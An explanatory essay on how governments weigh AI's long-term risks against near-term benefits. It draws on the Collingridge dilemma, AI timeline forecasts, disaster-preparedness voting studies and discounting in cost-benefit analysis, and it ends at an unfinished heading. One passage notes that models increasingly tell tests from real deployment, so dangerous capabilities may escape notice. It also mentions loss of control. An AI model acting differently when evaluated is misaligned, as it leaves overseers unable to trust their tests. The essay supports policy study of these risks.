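# Weighing Long-Term Risks of AI Against Near-Term Benefits in Policy Decisions

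## The problem of deciding about AI before its effects are known

Governments have to decide whether to act on artificial intelligence (AI) without knowing much of what they would like to know. The systems at issue are mostly general-purpose AI models, which can write text and software, answer scientific questions and, as "agents", carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. The benefits are already visible. Hospitals, laboratories and schools use these systems, and companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to run them. Some harms, such as AI-assisted fraud, are visible too. The gravest harms that researchers discuss have not happened, and nobody can say with confidence whether or when they will. A near-term benefit is a gain that people expect within a few years, such as output, investment, better public services or a lead over a rival country. A long-term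 risk is a possible harm, including human extinction, that lies further ahead or lasts very long.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report for the evaluation group METR, finds that public models are quickly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. In METR's original measurements, the length of task that leading models could complete, measured by how long it takes people, doubled every four months, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models' judgment lags behind their coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. The severe risks under discussion include cyberattacks, help with making biological or chemical weapons,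 and "loss of control", meaning AI systems that nobody can direct or reliably bring back under control. Loss of control is no longer a fringe worry. In a survey described in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026), dozens of current and former officials put its probability at 10% or higher.

A government in this position has roughly four options, which real policies usually combine. It can leave AI alone. It can prepare by hiring people who understand the technology, testing models and collecting reports of incidents, without yet forbidding anything. It can restrict AI by attaching conditions to certain uses or to the most capable models. Or it can temporarily pause some kind of development or release.

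Leaving AI alone, preparing for it, restricting it, and pausing its development can all fail if badly timed. If a government leaves AI alone for too long, its banks and hospitals may come to depend on systems it would now like to change. If it drops oversight because the first alarms came to nothing, it may lose that oversight just before it is needed. Inspectors who prepare too early may learn to examine a kind of system that companies then stop building, while a late start may leave a new office without staff when the first emergency comes. Restrictions written too early may target the wrong thing and stay in force anyway. If they come too late, a developer may already have published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which no one can recall after release. A pause that starts too late stops nothing important, while a premature one gives up benefits and may hand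 a lead to rivals who carry on. Researchers also learn little from a premature pause because the systems they most need to study do not exist yet.

It is disputed whether preparing too late is a worse error than preparing too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, sets out both sides. If AI able to transform society arrives in the early 2030s and governments have not prepared, companies may deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards, and regulators will improvise. If it arrives only in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will mainly have spent some money early, on evaluators and monitoring that are useful in any case. This looks like a strong argument for preparing early, but doing so also has real drawbacks that are hard to see. Large firms bear the expense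 of compliance more easily than start-ups do, badly drawn rules can hinder defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the research projects that people never began. The argument for preparing early also sets no limit on safety spending, because one can defend any increase by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

The two sides are partly talking about different policies, though. The cheap insurance in the first argument is preparation, meaning staff, tests and monitoring, while most of the hidden losses in the second come from restriction. A government could therefore accept that preparing too early costs little and still think that restricting AI too early would lead to large losses.

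### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The difficulty of the timing problem depends on what kind of ignorance the government faces. Economists use *risk* in a narrow sense, for decisions where one knows the possible outcomes and has good grounds for their probabilities. A motor insurer does not know which drivers will crash this year, but long records show about how many will, so it can set a premium.

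Under *uncertainty*, policymakers can list the possible outcomes but have no reliable basis for assigning them probabilities. In cybersecurity, for example, AI can find software flaws, which helps both attackers who want to exploit them and defenders who want to repair them. Either side may benefit more, and there is no reliable frequency from past experience with which to calculate the odds.

Under *deep uncertainty*, the parties to a decision cannot agree on the probabilities, on the model of how things work, or on the value of the outcomes. The arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, has all these features. When researchers surveyed AI experts in 2023, the median answer for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses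 to adopt the machines, it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues note that rewording the same question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years, and that prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power put the central date in the 2030s. Better definitions would remove only some of this disagreement. People with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about both timing and danger. Two people who accept the same forecast, such as a security official and a venture capitalist, may still disagree about what to do because they weigh the possible harms and gains differently.

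An insurer who is short of data can wait for more, but under deep uncertainty waiting may not lead to agreement, because the event in question could be what settles the argument. Sarma and colleagues therefore reject waiting for consensus as a policy. They compare deciding about AI to defence planning, where staff prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without first agreeing how likely each one is.

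### The Collingridge dilemma, the pacing problem and the evidence dilemma

The problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, is older than AI. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, gave the classic statement of it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society could still steer it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

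The Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki illustrates the problem with a standard example, the internet. It began as an American defence project and grew into a means of spreading information and opening up democratic debate, which its founders had not foreseen. Many people then assumed that its side effects would stay good. Governments and others later used it to restrict the same freedoms and to spread disinformation. By then, companies, habits and laws had formed around the existing network.

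Collingridge thought there were ways out of the dilemma, though people often quote it as if there were none. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work, much of which is about those ways out. Collingridge wanted decisions that people can correct later, which meant keeping several technical options open, choosing designs whose performance suffers little when someone has made a mistake, and watching for the point at which a technology becomes entrenched. A system of many small units leaves more room for correction than one that depends on a few very large units with specialised, expensive infrastructure. Advanced AI is closer to the second kind. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars,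 and the industry relies on very large data centres.

The trouble is also described as a *pacing problem*, because law changes more slowly than technology. A statute takes years to draft, debate and bring into force, and in that time a product can go from the laboratory to general use. Demos Helsinki gives the example of blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies, which spread for a decade while collective decisions about it had barely begun. The pacing problem overlaps with the Collingridge dilemma, but solving one would not solve the other. Even a parliament that could pass a law overnight would not know which law to pass until the technology's effects were clear.

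Demos Helsinki's own proposal is for regulators and developers to deal with each other early and often, trying out rules, assessing them and revising them, rather than to slow technology down or speed law up. This is sensible for harms that show up on a small scale and that people can repair. It helps less with a harm that would be very large the first time it occurred, because regulators might not learn that a rule had failed until the disaster had happened.

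Rivalry between countries can make it harder to decide about AI before its effects are known. In *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, the legal scholar Shen Wei argues that states help create the dilemma, which writers have treated too much as a fact about technology. States define "national security" broadly, with few rules of international law to stop them, and then impose export controls and investment screening that change how the technology develops before anyone knows its effects. These measures also cut countries off from one another. If Shen is right, governments cause some of the ignorance they complain about, because they learn less from each other's successes and mistakes.

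For AI, the most widely used formulation is now the *evidence dilemma*. Bengio and colleagues, who drew on more than 100 experts and on nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, observe that AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may adopt measures that are ineffective or harmful, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but Bengio and colleagues also warn that early action can entrench an ineffective measure. Firms build compliance departments around rules and agencies come to depend on them, so a poor rule may prove nearly as hard to remove as a poor technology.

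The newness of AI systems is only one reason evidence about their effects is slow to arrive. Pre-release tests do not reliably predict a model's benefits or harms in real use. Models have become better at distinguishing tests from real deployment, so a dangerous capability could escape notice. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep informative data private. Researchers have solid evidence on harms from AI-generated media and on software vulnerabilities, but they rely on laboratory studies, modelling and theoretical argument for dangers from future capabilities. Requiring the same standard of proof for every risk would in practice favour action on the risks that have already materialised.

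### Reactive and deliberate governance

Governments commonly handle such situations through *reactive governance*, making rules only after harm has occurred and become public. This approach has advantages, since after an accident regulators know what went wrong, victims can describe the harm, and voters will support a remedy. It may work quite well for harms that are small, frequent and reparable. It fails when the first harm is very large or irreversible, or when the damage is so spread out that no single event draws attention to it.

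*Deliberate governance* means choosing in advance, by a stated method, when and how to act on a technology. It need not involve restriction. Suppose two governments pass no law on AI this year. One has not thought about it, while the other has asked what further evidence would change its mind, told an agency to collect that evidence, and set a date to review the decision. Only the second has deliberately chosen to wait. A restriction can also be purely reactive, as when a legislature rushes through a ban after a scandal.

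Deliberate governance can also mean responding to different problems at different times. Sarma and colleagues suggest that security measures should respond as soon as a model demonstrates a dangerous capability, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern even before it is sold. Policies for displaced workers can wait until wage and employment data show an effect. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts. Governments still need to prepare the policies for workers in advance, because better unemployment insurance or a retraining programme takes years of legislative and administrative work. A government that starts only after people have lost their jobs will be too late to help them.

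### Forecasts that blur the near and the long term

The term "long-term" has always conflated how far off a harm is with how long its effects last. A permanent loss of control over AI would be long-term in the second sense even if it happened next year. It was once natural to sort AI policy by date, with benefits and everyday harms in this decade and catastrophic risks later, but that division has become hard to maintain.

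Some forecasters think it could happen about that soon. The clearest case is the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes regular forecasts and whose estimates have moved a good deal within one year. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, from April, Daniel Kokotajlo brought forward the median date for AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), from August, reported only a slight further change. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace the world's best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

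The biggest cause of the November revision was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, even using their most aggressive model, they had estimated less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Most of the evidence behind METR's estimate is not public, because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR had found most informative. METR also cautioned that much of the redacted material allowed several plausible readings.

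Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to doubt the conclusions others drew from them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that faster AI research at one company is evidence about the automation of AI research and little else. Developing AI that beats experts in every field may require data from outside AI research, which takes time to gather. Extra computing power for experiments may also explain much of the acceleration, and the productivity figures that some commentators used look too high. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had reported that AI made their work up to twelve times faster. Tadepalli calculates that if the gain were even sevenfold, the company would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such trade-offs, their answers implied a gain of about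 1.3 times.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dissent more broadly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is a transformative technology like electricity and the internet, not a separate species or a superintelligent actor. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, helps locate the disagreement by separating three claims that are often made together: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond human ability, and that such systems will then transform the world very fast. METR's findings bear on the first claim, which someone could accept while still expecting the transformation described in the third to take decades.

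*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress and found that most people had expected too little. Among the forecasting groups, the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress. Those who expected too much were mostly company leaders, and they were off by a small margin. The test covered a short period and measured progress in AI rather than harm from it, but it is a reason not to dismiss the early dates merely because they sound extreme. The sharp shift in dates between August and November is also a reason not to base policy on any one of them.

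In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under one half, and concludes that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that or has no fallback if the decisive events come later. This requirement is hard to meet because, as Sarma and colleagues concede, many of the preparations they recommend would not mature in time under the shortest credible forecasts. That is an argument for starting with the preparations a government can finish quickly.

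## Why near-term benefits weigh most in government decisions

Preparing for AI costs money now and may show no result for years, even where a government can finish the work quickly. Governments tend to put off this kind of spending, and did so long before AI. Natural disasters in the United States are the best-studied case. *Ready When the Big One Comes?* (Bechtel and Mannino, 2021) reports that federal authorities spent about thirty times as much on disaster relief as on preparation between 1985 and 2010. Researchers can check explanations against data because disasters recur, hit some places and miss others, and leave records of damage, spending and votes. There are no such records for AI catastrophes. Much of the evidence on voters and politicians therefore comes from floods, storms and ageing bridges, and applies to AI only by analogy.

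### Elections that come before the harm

The usual explanation is electoral. Politicians who face voters in two years take the blame for the higher taxes or forgone projects that an expensive precaution requires, while the benefit may arrive under a successor, who will get the credit. If they skip the precaution, they may have retired by the time anyone notices. On this account, politicians who want re-election will spend on things whose benefits voters notice by polling day.

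Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters create this incentive. They combined county records of disaster damage and of federal spending on relief and preparedness with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops and grants for clearing debris. Preparedness included flood control, firefighter training and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes. Healy and Malhotra examined whether the president's party did better in a county if the government had spent more there in the three years before the election. They allowed for the county's usual leanings, the national swing, the disaster damage and the party's previous result.

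More disaster relief brought the president's party more votes. An increase from $1 to $10 a person went with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Over about the same period, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

This imbalance looks expensive. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on preparedness over two four-year election cycles cut damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. The extra 1% was $6.7 million and 0.105% of average damage was about $49 million, so each extra dollar spent saved a little over $7 within one cycle. Flood defences last longer than four years, and including later cycles, with a 4% yearly interest rate and 6% yearly depreciation, raised the saving to about $15.

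The $15 figure is imprecise. Given the standard error of the underlying estimate, the saving within one cycle could plausibly be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. The figure is also an average over the projects that the government chose to fund, and the next project on the list would probably save less. Other estimates still suggest that prevention saves more than it costs. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* gives a range of $4 to $15 saved per dollar.

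Healy and Malhotra's results fit the election-timing explanation poorly, although they call voters myopic. Spending in the year before an election affected votes about as much as spending over the full three years. Voters also did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, when no successor could have taken the credit.

*Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters* (Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas, 2023) reports similar evidence from a survey of more than 1,500 Canadian local politicians over three years. The survey asked them to imagine a major bridge in very poor repair. They could patch it quickly and gain ten years, or accept five years of disrupted traffic to build a new one that would last at least sixty. A majority chose the new bridge each year. When the question made the disruption worse and more vivid, support for the new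 bridge fell by about 12 percentage points. How soon the politicians faced an election made no detectable difference.

Canadian councillors usually win re-election, which may make them less worried about it, and choosing a hypothetical bridge has no real consequences for them. National politicians in a close race could behave differently. But it seems that politicians can neglect prevention even when no election is near, so election timing cannot fully explain why they do.

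### Prevention whose success is invisible

Voters notice the benefit of disaster relief more easily than the benefit of prevention. Someone who receives a relief cheque can see what the government did, but to appreciate a levee that held, a voter has to imagine the flood it prevented. Journalists also have more to report about rescue workers after a hurricane than about a drainage project in a quiet year.

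Healy and Malhotra had no measure of media coverage, so they could not test this explanation fully. They did find that larger preparedness projects won no more votes than smaller ones. Some of their individual cases are more informative. In January 2005 experts described the levees of California's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans later that year. Katrina had not made the Central Valley any more likely to flood, but it had shown people what a levee failure looks like. In 2006 Californians approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, with 64% in favour statewide and 67% in Los Angeles County, which would see little direct benefit.

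Such attention can fade quickly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood and hurricane protection as their top concern. Part of the drop may reflect differences between the two questions, or a belief that the work was already being done.

Governments can also overspend on prevention when people see it every day. Healy and Malhotra suggest airport security after the attacks of September 11, 2001 as a possible example. They also offer tentative evidence that officials can make less conspicuous work visible. In the late 1990s FEMA, the federal disaster agency, ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses and leaders. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the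 change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9% higher in the counties that took part, though other differences between counties could explain this. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the same day that it apparently helped to limit the damage from an earthquake near Seattle.

This problem is worse for AI safety. If a company finds a dangerous capability in testing and fixes it before release, the public sees an ordinary product launch. An engineer can measure how high the water rose against a levee, but if a feared AI catastrophe never comes, nobody can easily tell whether the precautions worked or the danger was imaginary.

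### Voters or politicians' beliefs about voters

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure". In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (*Journal of Politics*, 2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short say this misreads the election results. They argue that voters cannot reward spending they have never heard of, so a lack of votes for prevention does not show that people oppose it. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* summarizes the study for general readers.

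Gilens and colleagues surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In 2021, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Clear majorities preferred prevention even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government. Respondents in 2023 also strongly preferred prevention, although support for spending more on it had fallen by 6.6 points.

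Most people will say they like prevention when they give up nothing by saying so, so the researchers tested whether they meant it. Before mentioning prevention, they asked people what came to mind about spending on disasters. Some 30% brought up prevention and 33% relief. Arguments for relief reduced support for prevention only modestly. The researchers also described a governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Spending on prevention raised support for the governor 3.3 times as much as spending on relief.

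Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put eleven measures devoted to disaster preparedness to voters at general elections. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put to voters at general elections in a similar period. The sample is small, and legislatures probably hold these votes when they expect to win, sometimes just after a disaster. The two sides in this dispute interpret the vote on California's 2006 flood bonds differently. Healy and Malhotra take it as evidence that it took Katrina to make people care. Gilens and colleagues point out that a poll two weeks earlier found about 60% in favour, close to the actual result, which suggests that people vote on prevention much as they tell pollsters they will.

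A more basic limit of the experiment with the governor is that the researchers told people what the governor had done. Outside a survey, somebody has to bring prevention to voters' attention, and often nobody does. Both studies could therefore be right, since voters may like prevention when they hear about it and still fail to reward it in ordinary elections.

Bechtel and Mannino's own survey fits this reading. They asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness, as Gilens and colleagues note, which is far from the government's actual ratio. In a separate question about a flood-control dam, support depended on what respondents learned about the dam's cost and effectiveness. Having lived through a disaster made no systematic difference, which counts against the idea that the public has to suffer a harm before it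 will pay to prevent the next one.

Politicians may underestimate voters' support for prevention, which would help explain why they do not offer more of it. In *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) ran a survey experiment on state legislators and the public. The public was as interested in preparedness as in relief, and the legislators were open to spending more on preparedness. Yet the legislators reported being less responsive to attentive voters on preparedness than on relief. According to the 2035 Initiative, legislators typically assume that the public cares more about relief and that relief will do more to get them re-elected.

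The Canadian politicians who thought that voters focus on the short term were also 16 percentage points less likely to choose to replace the bridge. Of all the politicians, 48% leaned towards the view that voters are short-sighted and 35% towards the opposite view. King's College London's *Politicians hold 'pessimistic view' of voters' capabilities* (2024) describes interviews with almost 1,000 politicians in several countries, who also tended to see voters as more concerned about the short term than the long term. Citizens had very different views of how people vote.

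None of this proves that the beliefs cause the decisions. A councillor who already prefers quick repairs may find it convenient to think that voters do too. But the beliefs have some basis, since relief won votes in Healy and Malhotra's data and preparedness did not. A legislator who has watched this happen for twenty years may correctly predict how people will vote even while misjudging what they want. I don't expect better polling alone to change such a legislator's behaviour. Publicity might do more, because it would give voters something to reward. In Georgia Tech's account, Nicholas Short, one of the three researchers behind the *Journal of Politics* study, similarly advises officials that a backlash is unlikely if a project is bipartisan, avoids waste and comes with an explanation of the losses it should prevent.

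Public indifference to AI's risks is a weak explanation for why governments favour its near-term benefits. Powell and Jung (2026), in *Acceleration is not a strategy*, a paper for the British think tank IPPR, cite a survey in which 34% of people in the UK placed AI among the greatest risks to humanity. AI ranked third, behind climate change and war, up from tenth in 2022. In the same period, the British government shifted its emphasis from safety towards faster growth of the AI sector. This suggests that the government was not simply following the public, though people who tell a pollster they are worried may not accept higher taxes or slower growth in return for precautions.

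### Distrust of promised benefits

People may care about the future and still refuse to pay for it if they doubt that the benefit will arrive. In *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2012) designed an experiment to separate this doubt from impatience. They told Americans that Social Security, the public pension system, would eventually run short of money, and proposed modest tax rises and benefit cuts now to avoid much larger ones later. Some participants read that the crisis would otherwise come in five years, and others that it would come in forty.

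In *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, Jacobs and Matthews (2013) report that support for the reform was nearly 20% higher when the crisis was five years away than when it was further off. The delay mattered only to people with little trust in government, and its effect shrank when people were told that the reform would be easy to carry out. The researchers found little sign that people placed a low value on the future or expected to die before they benefited. People worried instead that the forecasts would prove wrong or that a later government would spend the money on something else.

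This result does not fully hold for disasters. In Bechtel and Mannino's survey, more patient people were more willing to fund preparedness, so impatience seems to play some part. In the survey by Gilens and colleagues, even people with low trust in government preferred prevention to relief. One likely reason for the difference is that a levee remains in place once it is built, whereas a pension fund requires politicians to leave it alone for forty years.

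Much of AI policy, like a pension fund, depends on promises being kept later. A testing institute is useful only if later governments keep funding it, and a company's safety commitment is useful only if the company keeps it when a rival releases a better model. Citizens who doubt such promises are not necessarily short-sighted. In follow-up studies, Jacobs and Matthews found that Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for education and the environment when the law reserved the revenue for that purpose in a trust fund. People were also more willing to pay for infrastructure controlled by their local government than by Congress. A government might win more public support for long-term AI precautions by showing how it will bind its successors than by describing the danger again.

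### Benefits that are concentrated and counted

Healy and Malhotra also found that voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals. Relief for communities, such as grants for clearing debris, won no detectable votes, even though it also came after a disaster and was easy to see. A person who receives a payment enjoys all of it and bears a tiny share of the cost, which falls on every taxpayer. Prevention rarely pays individuals directly. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to them, too little to tell whether voters would have rewarded such payments.

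AI policy has the same imbalance. A new data centre is visible and benefits identifiable people, such as its owner and construction crew, and a mayor can attend the opening. If a safety rule prevents an engineered pandemic, the people it saves do not know that it saved them, and most of them may live in other countries. The companies that must comply know what the rule costs them, so they have a strong reason to object, while no particular person has much reason to defend it.

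The benefits are also easier to measure. Statistical agencies already record construction and equipment purchases, so a government can estimate investment in data centres and revise the figure as new data come in. No agency publishes regular figures for the chance of losing control of AI, so officials have to rely on arguments about that risk when they compare it with the benefits. Economists have methods for estimating the risk, including a discount rate for distant harms, but people dispute those estimates much more than they dispute a count of building permits.

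However, governments may not measure the benefits that matter most to citizens. Company spending on data centres does not show whether medical care or teaching has improved. Powell and Jung make a similar complaint about Europe, where they say governments judge their success mainly by investment and the growth of the AI sector, while uses of AI that serve the public appear mostly as case studies. In earlier IPPR research, 85% of AI applications were meant for general improvements to business processes, and only 15% for specific problems in specific sectors.

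Powell and Jung argue that AI's risks are quickly becoming obvious while most people are still waiting for the benefits. If so, governments may be favouring near-term activity, which shows up in the statistics whether or not anyone is better off, rather than near-term benefits.

### Rivalry between states and pressure from companies

The change in governments' priorities is visible in the statements their leaders sign. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) traces statements from 2016 onwards by the G7, a group of large advanced economies. In 2023, G7 members produced a code of conduct that asked developers to test for biological threats and for models that could copy themselves. Their 2025 statement on AI and prosperity does not contain the word "safety". It covers adoption, energy and help for small businesses, and the main risks it discusses are strain on power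 grids and the risk that some people will miss out.

Communiqués are weak evidence about policy, because leaders can drop a word without closing a testing programme. Kraus lists many safety efforts that continued in 2025, including new laws in American states and joint testing by government institutes. But the G7 statement fits a wider shift in emphasis away from safety. The British and American safety institutes both dropped "safety" from their names that year, and NATO began to stress rapid adoption.

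Kraus names the Trump administration's influence as the chief cause, along with competition between states, industry pressure and AI's commercial success. A country that slows its own AI companies bears all the losses, in investment and perhaps in military strength, but shares any reduction in global risk with every other country. That reduction may be small if companies elsewhere carry on. Each government can prefer speed even if all of them would be safer slowing down together. Countries that are already behind feel this pressure strongly. At the time of Kraus's analysis, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15%, which left little for other countries. Allies of the United States had another reason to be cautious about regulating, since the Trump administration was threatening tariffs over foreign digital rules that it considered unfair to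 American companies.

Reddy (2026), in *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety*, written for the Indian think tank Takshashila, describes how this rivalry can reinforce itself. Fear of falling behind leads a state to subsidise AI, which attracts investment and improves its systems. This alarms its rivals, who subsidise AI too. Fear also makes states unwilling to accept binding agreements, and the agreements they do reach are too weak to reassure anyone, so the fear persists. Visible harm and public anger should lead to regulation that slows this cycle. Reddy thinks that regulation comes late, because harms take time to surface, and that companies use part of the growing investment to lobby against it.

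Reddy's account of the mechanism is plausible, but it includes no measurements of how strong each part is. Rivalry is a real obstacle to a pause or to rules that delay a release by a year, but it is a much weaker reason to neglect preparation, which barely reduces a country's lead. The process can also be interrupted. Reddy notes that governments began to consider pre-release oversight after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to exploit software vulnerabilities on its own.

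The clearest example of industry pressure in Kraus's account comes from France. In 2022 France proposed extending the European Union's AI Act to general-purpose models, but by late 2023 France, Germany and Italy were opposing such rules and calling for voluntary self-regulation. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT and a new French company, Mistral, raised €105 million. Mistral co-founder Cédric O, a former secretary of state for digital affairs and a founding member of President Macron's party, warned that heavy compliance costs "could kill Mistral".

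Lobbying may have changed France's position. But Macron had supported start-ups since taking office in 2017, and even a government with no ties to Mistral might have wanted to protect the country's only serious entrant in a race dominated by Americans. Kraus says only that lobbying has "likely" played a role in moving the wider debate away from risk. The direct evidence that lobbying mattered is weaker than the argument that it should. A few companies stand to gain or lose enormous sums from AI rules, so they have good reason to follow every draft, while ordinary citizens each have little reason to do so.

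### When a preference for near-term benefits is sound

Favouring near-term benefits can be reasonable, because some of those benefits are lives saved. If a diagnostic system would save 1,000 people a year, a safety review that delays it by a year would lead to about 1,000 deaths. If the accident reviewers fear would kill a million people, the review must lower its probability by more than 0.1 percentage points to save more lives than the delay loses. The review might do that, but the 1,000 deaths are nearly certain, and dismissing them because a million is a larger number would leave out part of the comparison.

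Moving faster now could also make safety easier later. Growth pays for research and competent regulators. A country with strong AI companies has more say over international rules than one that only buys AI products. Kraus, who is critical of the retreat from safety, grants that avoiding burdensome rules could speed up progress in medicine and help democracies compete with China. Rules written later may also fit the technology better. For example, a requirement to test each model once before release makes little sense for systems that keep learning after release.

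Like reactive governance, this reply suits harms that a society can repair. If the harm is permanent, there might be no later chance to spend the money. The reply also depends on someone spending the money on safety. A government that promises to pay for precautions out of future AI profits is asking for the kind of trust that many of Jacobs and Matthews's respondents refused to give.

A careful government and a careless one may both choose the near-term benefit, so telling bias from sound judgment requires looking at how the government reached its decision. A careful government could say how large the risk would have to be before it chose differently. If no estimate would change its decision, it has not weighed the risk. A careful government would also hold claims about benefits and risks to the same standard of proof. Ministers are using two standards if they accept a consultant's forecast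 of AI-driven growth in 2035 but consider only harms that have already happened. Their choices also should not swing with publicity when the underlying danger has stayed the same, although a disaster elsewhere can teach them something new.

The best test of whether near-term benefits explain a government's decisions is how it treats precautions that would barely reduce those benefits. Healy and Malhotra calculated that an extra dollar per person for disaster preparedness in the 2000 election cycle would have cost about $291 million and brought a net gain of around $4 billion. The true gain was probably smaller, for the reasons that apply to the $15 estimate. Even with the extra dollar, relief spending would have been more than ten times preparedness spending, and no disaster victim would have had to go without help. The value of relief therefore cannot explain why the government did not spend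 the extra dollar. Similarly, a government may well be right not to delay a medical AI system that patients need, but their needs cannot explain a refusal to pay for a small team of model testers who would not delay any medicine.

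## Counting long-term risk in a cost-benefit analysis

A government can include a future AI catastrophe in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, even with no past ones to learn from. Agencies already use this method for road safety and air pollution. Analysts multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results to get the policy's expected value.

Suppose a rule costs *C* a year, a catastrophe would cause a loss of *L*, and the rule would remove a share *s* of the chance that the catastrophe happens that year. If that chance is *p* without the rule, the rule prevents an expected loss of *p* × *s* × *L*. It is worth having if this exceeds *C*, which means that the government should act if

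*p* > *C* / (*s* × *L*).

If a rule costs $10 billion a year and removes a fifth of the risk of a $5 trillion catastrophe, its break-even probability is 1% a year ($10 billion divided by $1 trillion, a fifth of the loss). A government should adopt the rule if it puts the annual risk at 3%, but not if it puts it at 0.2%. Officials only have to agree on whether the probability is above or below 1%. They also need a rough estimate of how well the rule works, because the break-even probability would rise to 10% if the rule removed only a fiftieth of the risk.

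This version of the test treats the decision as now or never. A government that expects to learn more soon may also want to count option value, the value of keeping a choice open until it knows more.

### Discounting

Agencies reduce the value of future gains and losses by a yearly percentage called the discount rate. According to Shulman and Thornley in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the usual reasons are that money spent now could have earned a return elsewhere and that people prefer to have good things sooner. They report that the US Environmental Protection Agency uses rates of 2% and 3%, and the federal office that reviews regulations tells agencies to try 3% and 7%.

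The choice of discount rate matters much more for distant losses than for near ones. The last column below shows the $10 billion rule at each rate, assuming that a year's spending protects against a catastrophe that would occur 5 or 50 years later.

| Time until the loss | Discount rate | What a $1 trillion loss counts as today | Break-even probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 3% | $863 billion | 1.2% |
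| 5 years | 7% | $713 billion | 1.4% |
| 50 years | 3% | $228 billion | 4.4% |
| 50 years | 7% | $34 billion | 29% |

If AI's worst risks were fifty years away, an official could determine whether they outweighed the near-term benefits just by choosing a discount rate. That choice matters less if very powerful AI arrives within a few years, as some forecasters expect.

The dispute remains, though, because extinction would also prevent everything that would have come later. At a 3% annual discount rate, one life today counts as much as 2.6 million lives five hundred years from now. Investment returns are a good reason to discount money, but much less obviously a reason to treat a later death as less bad.

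### The value of a statistical life

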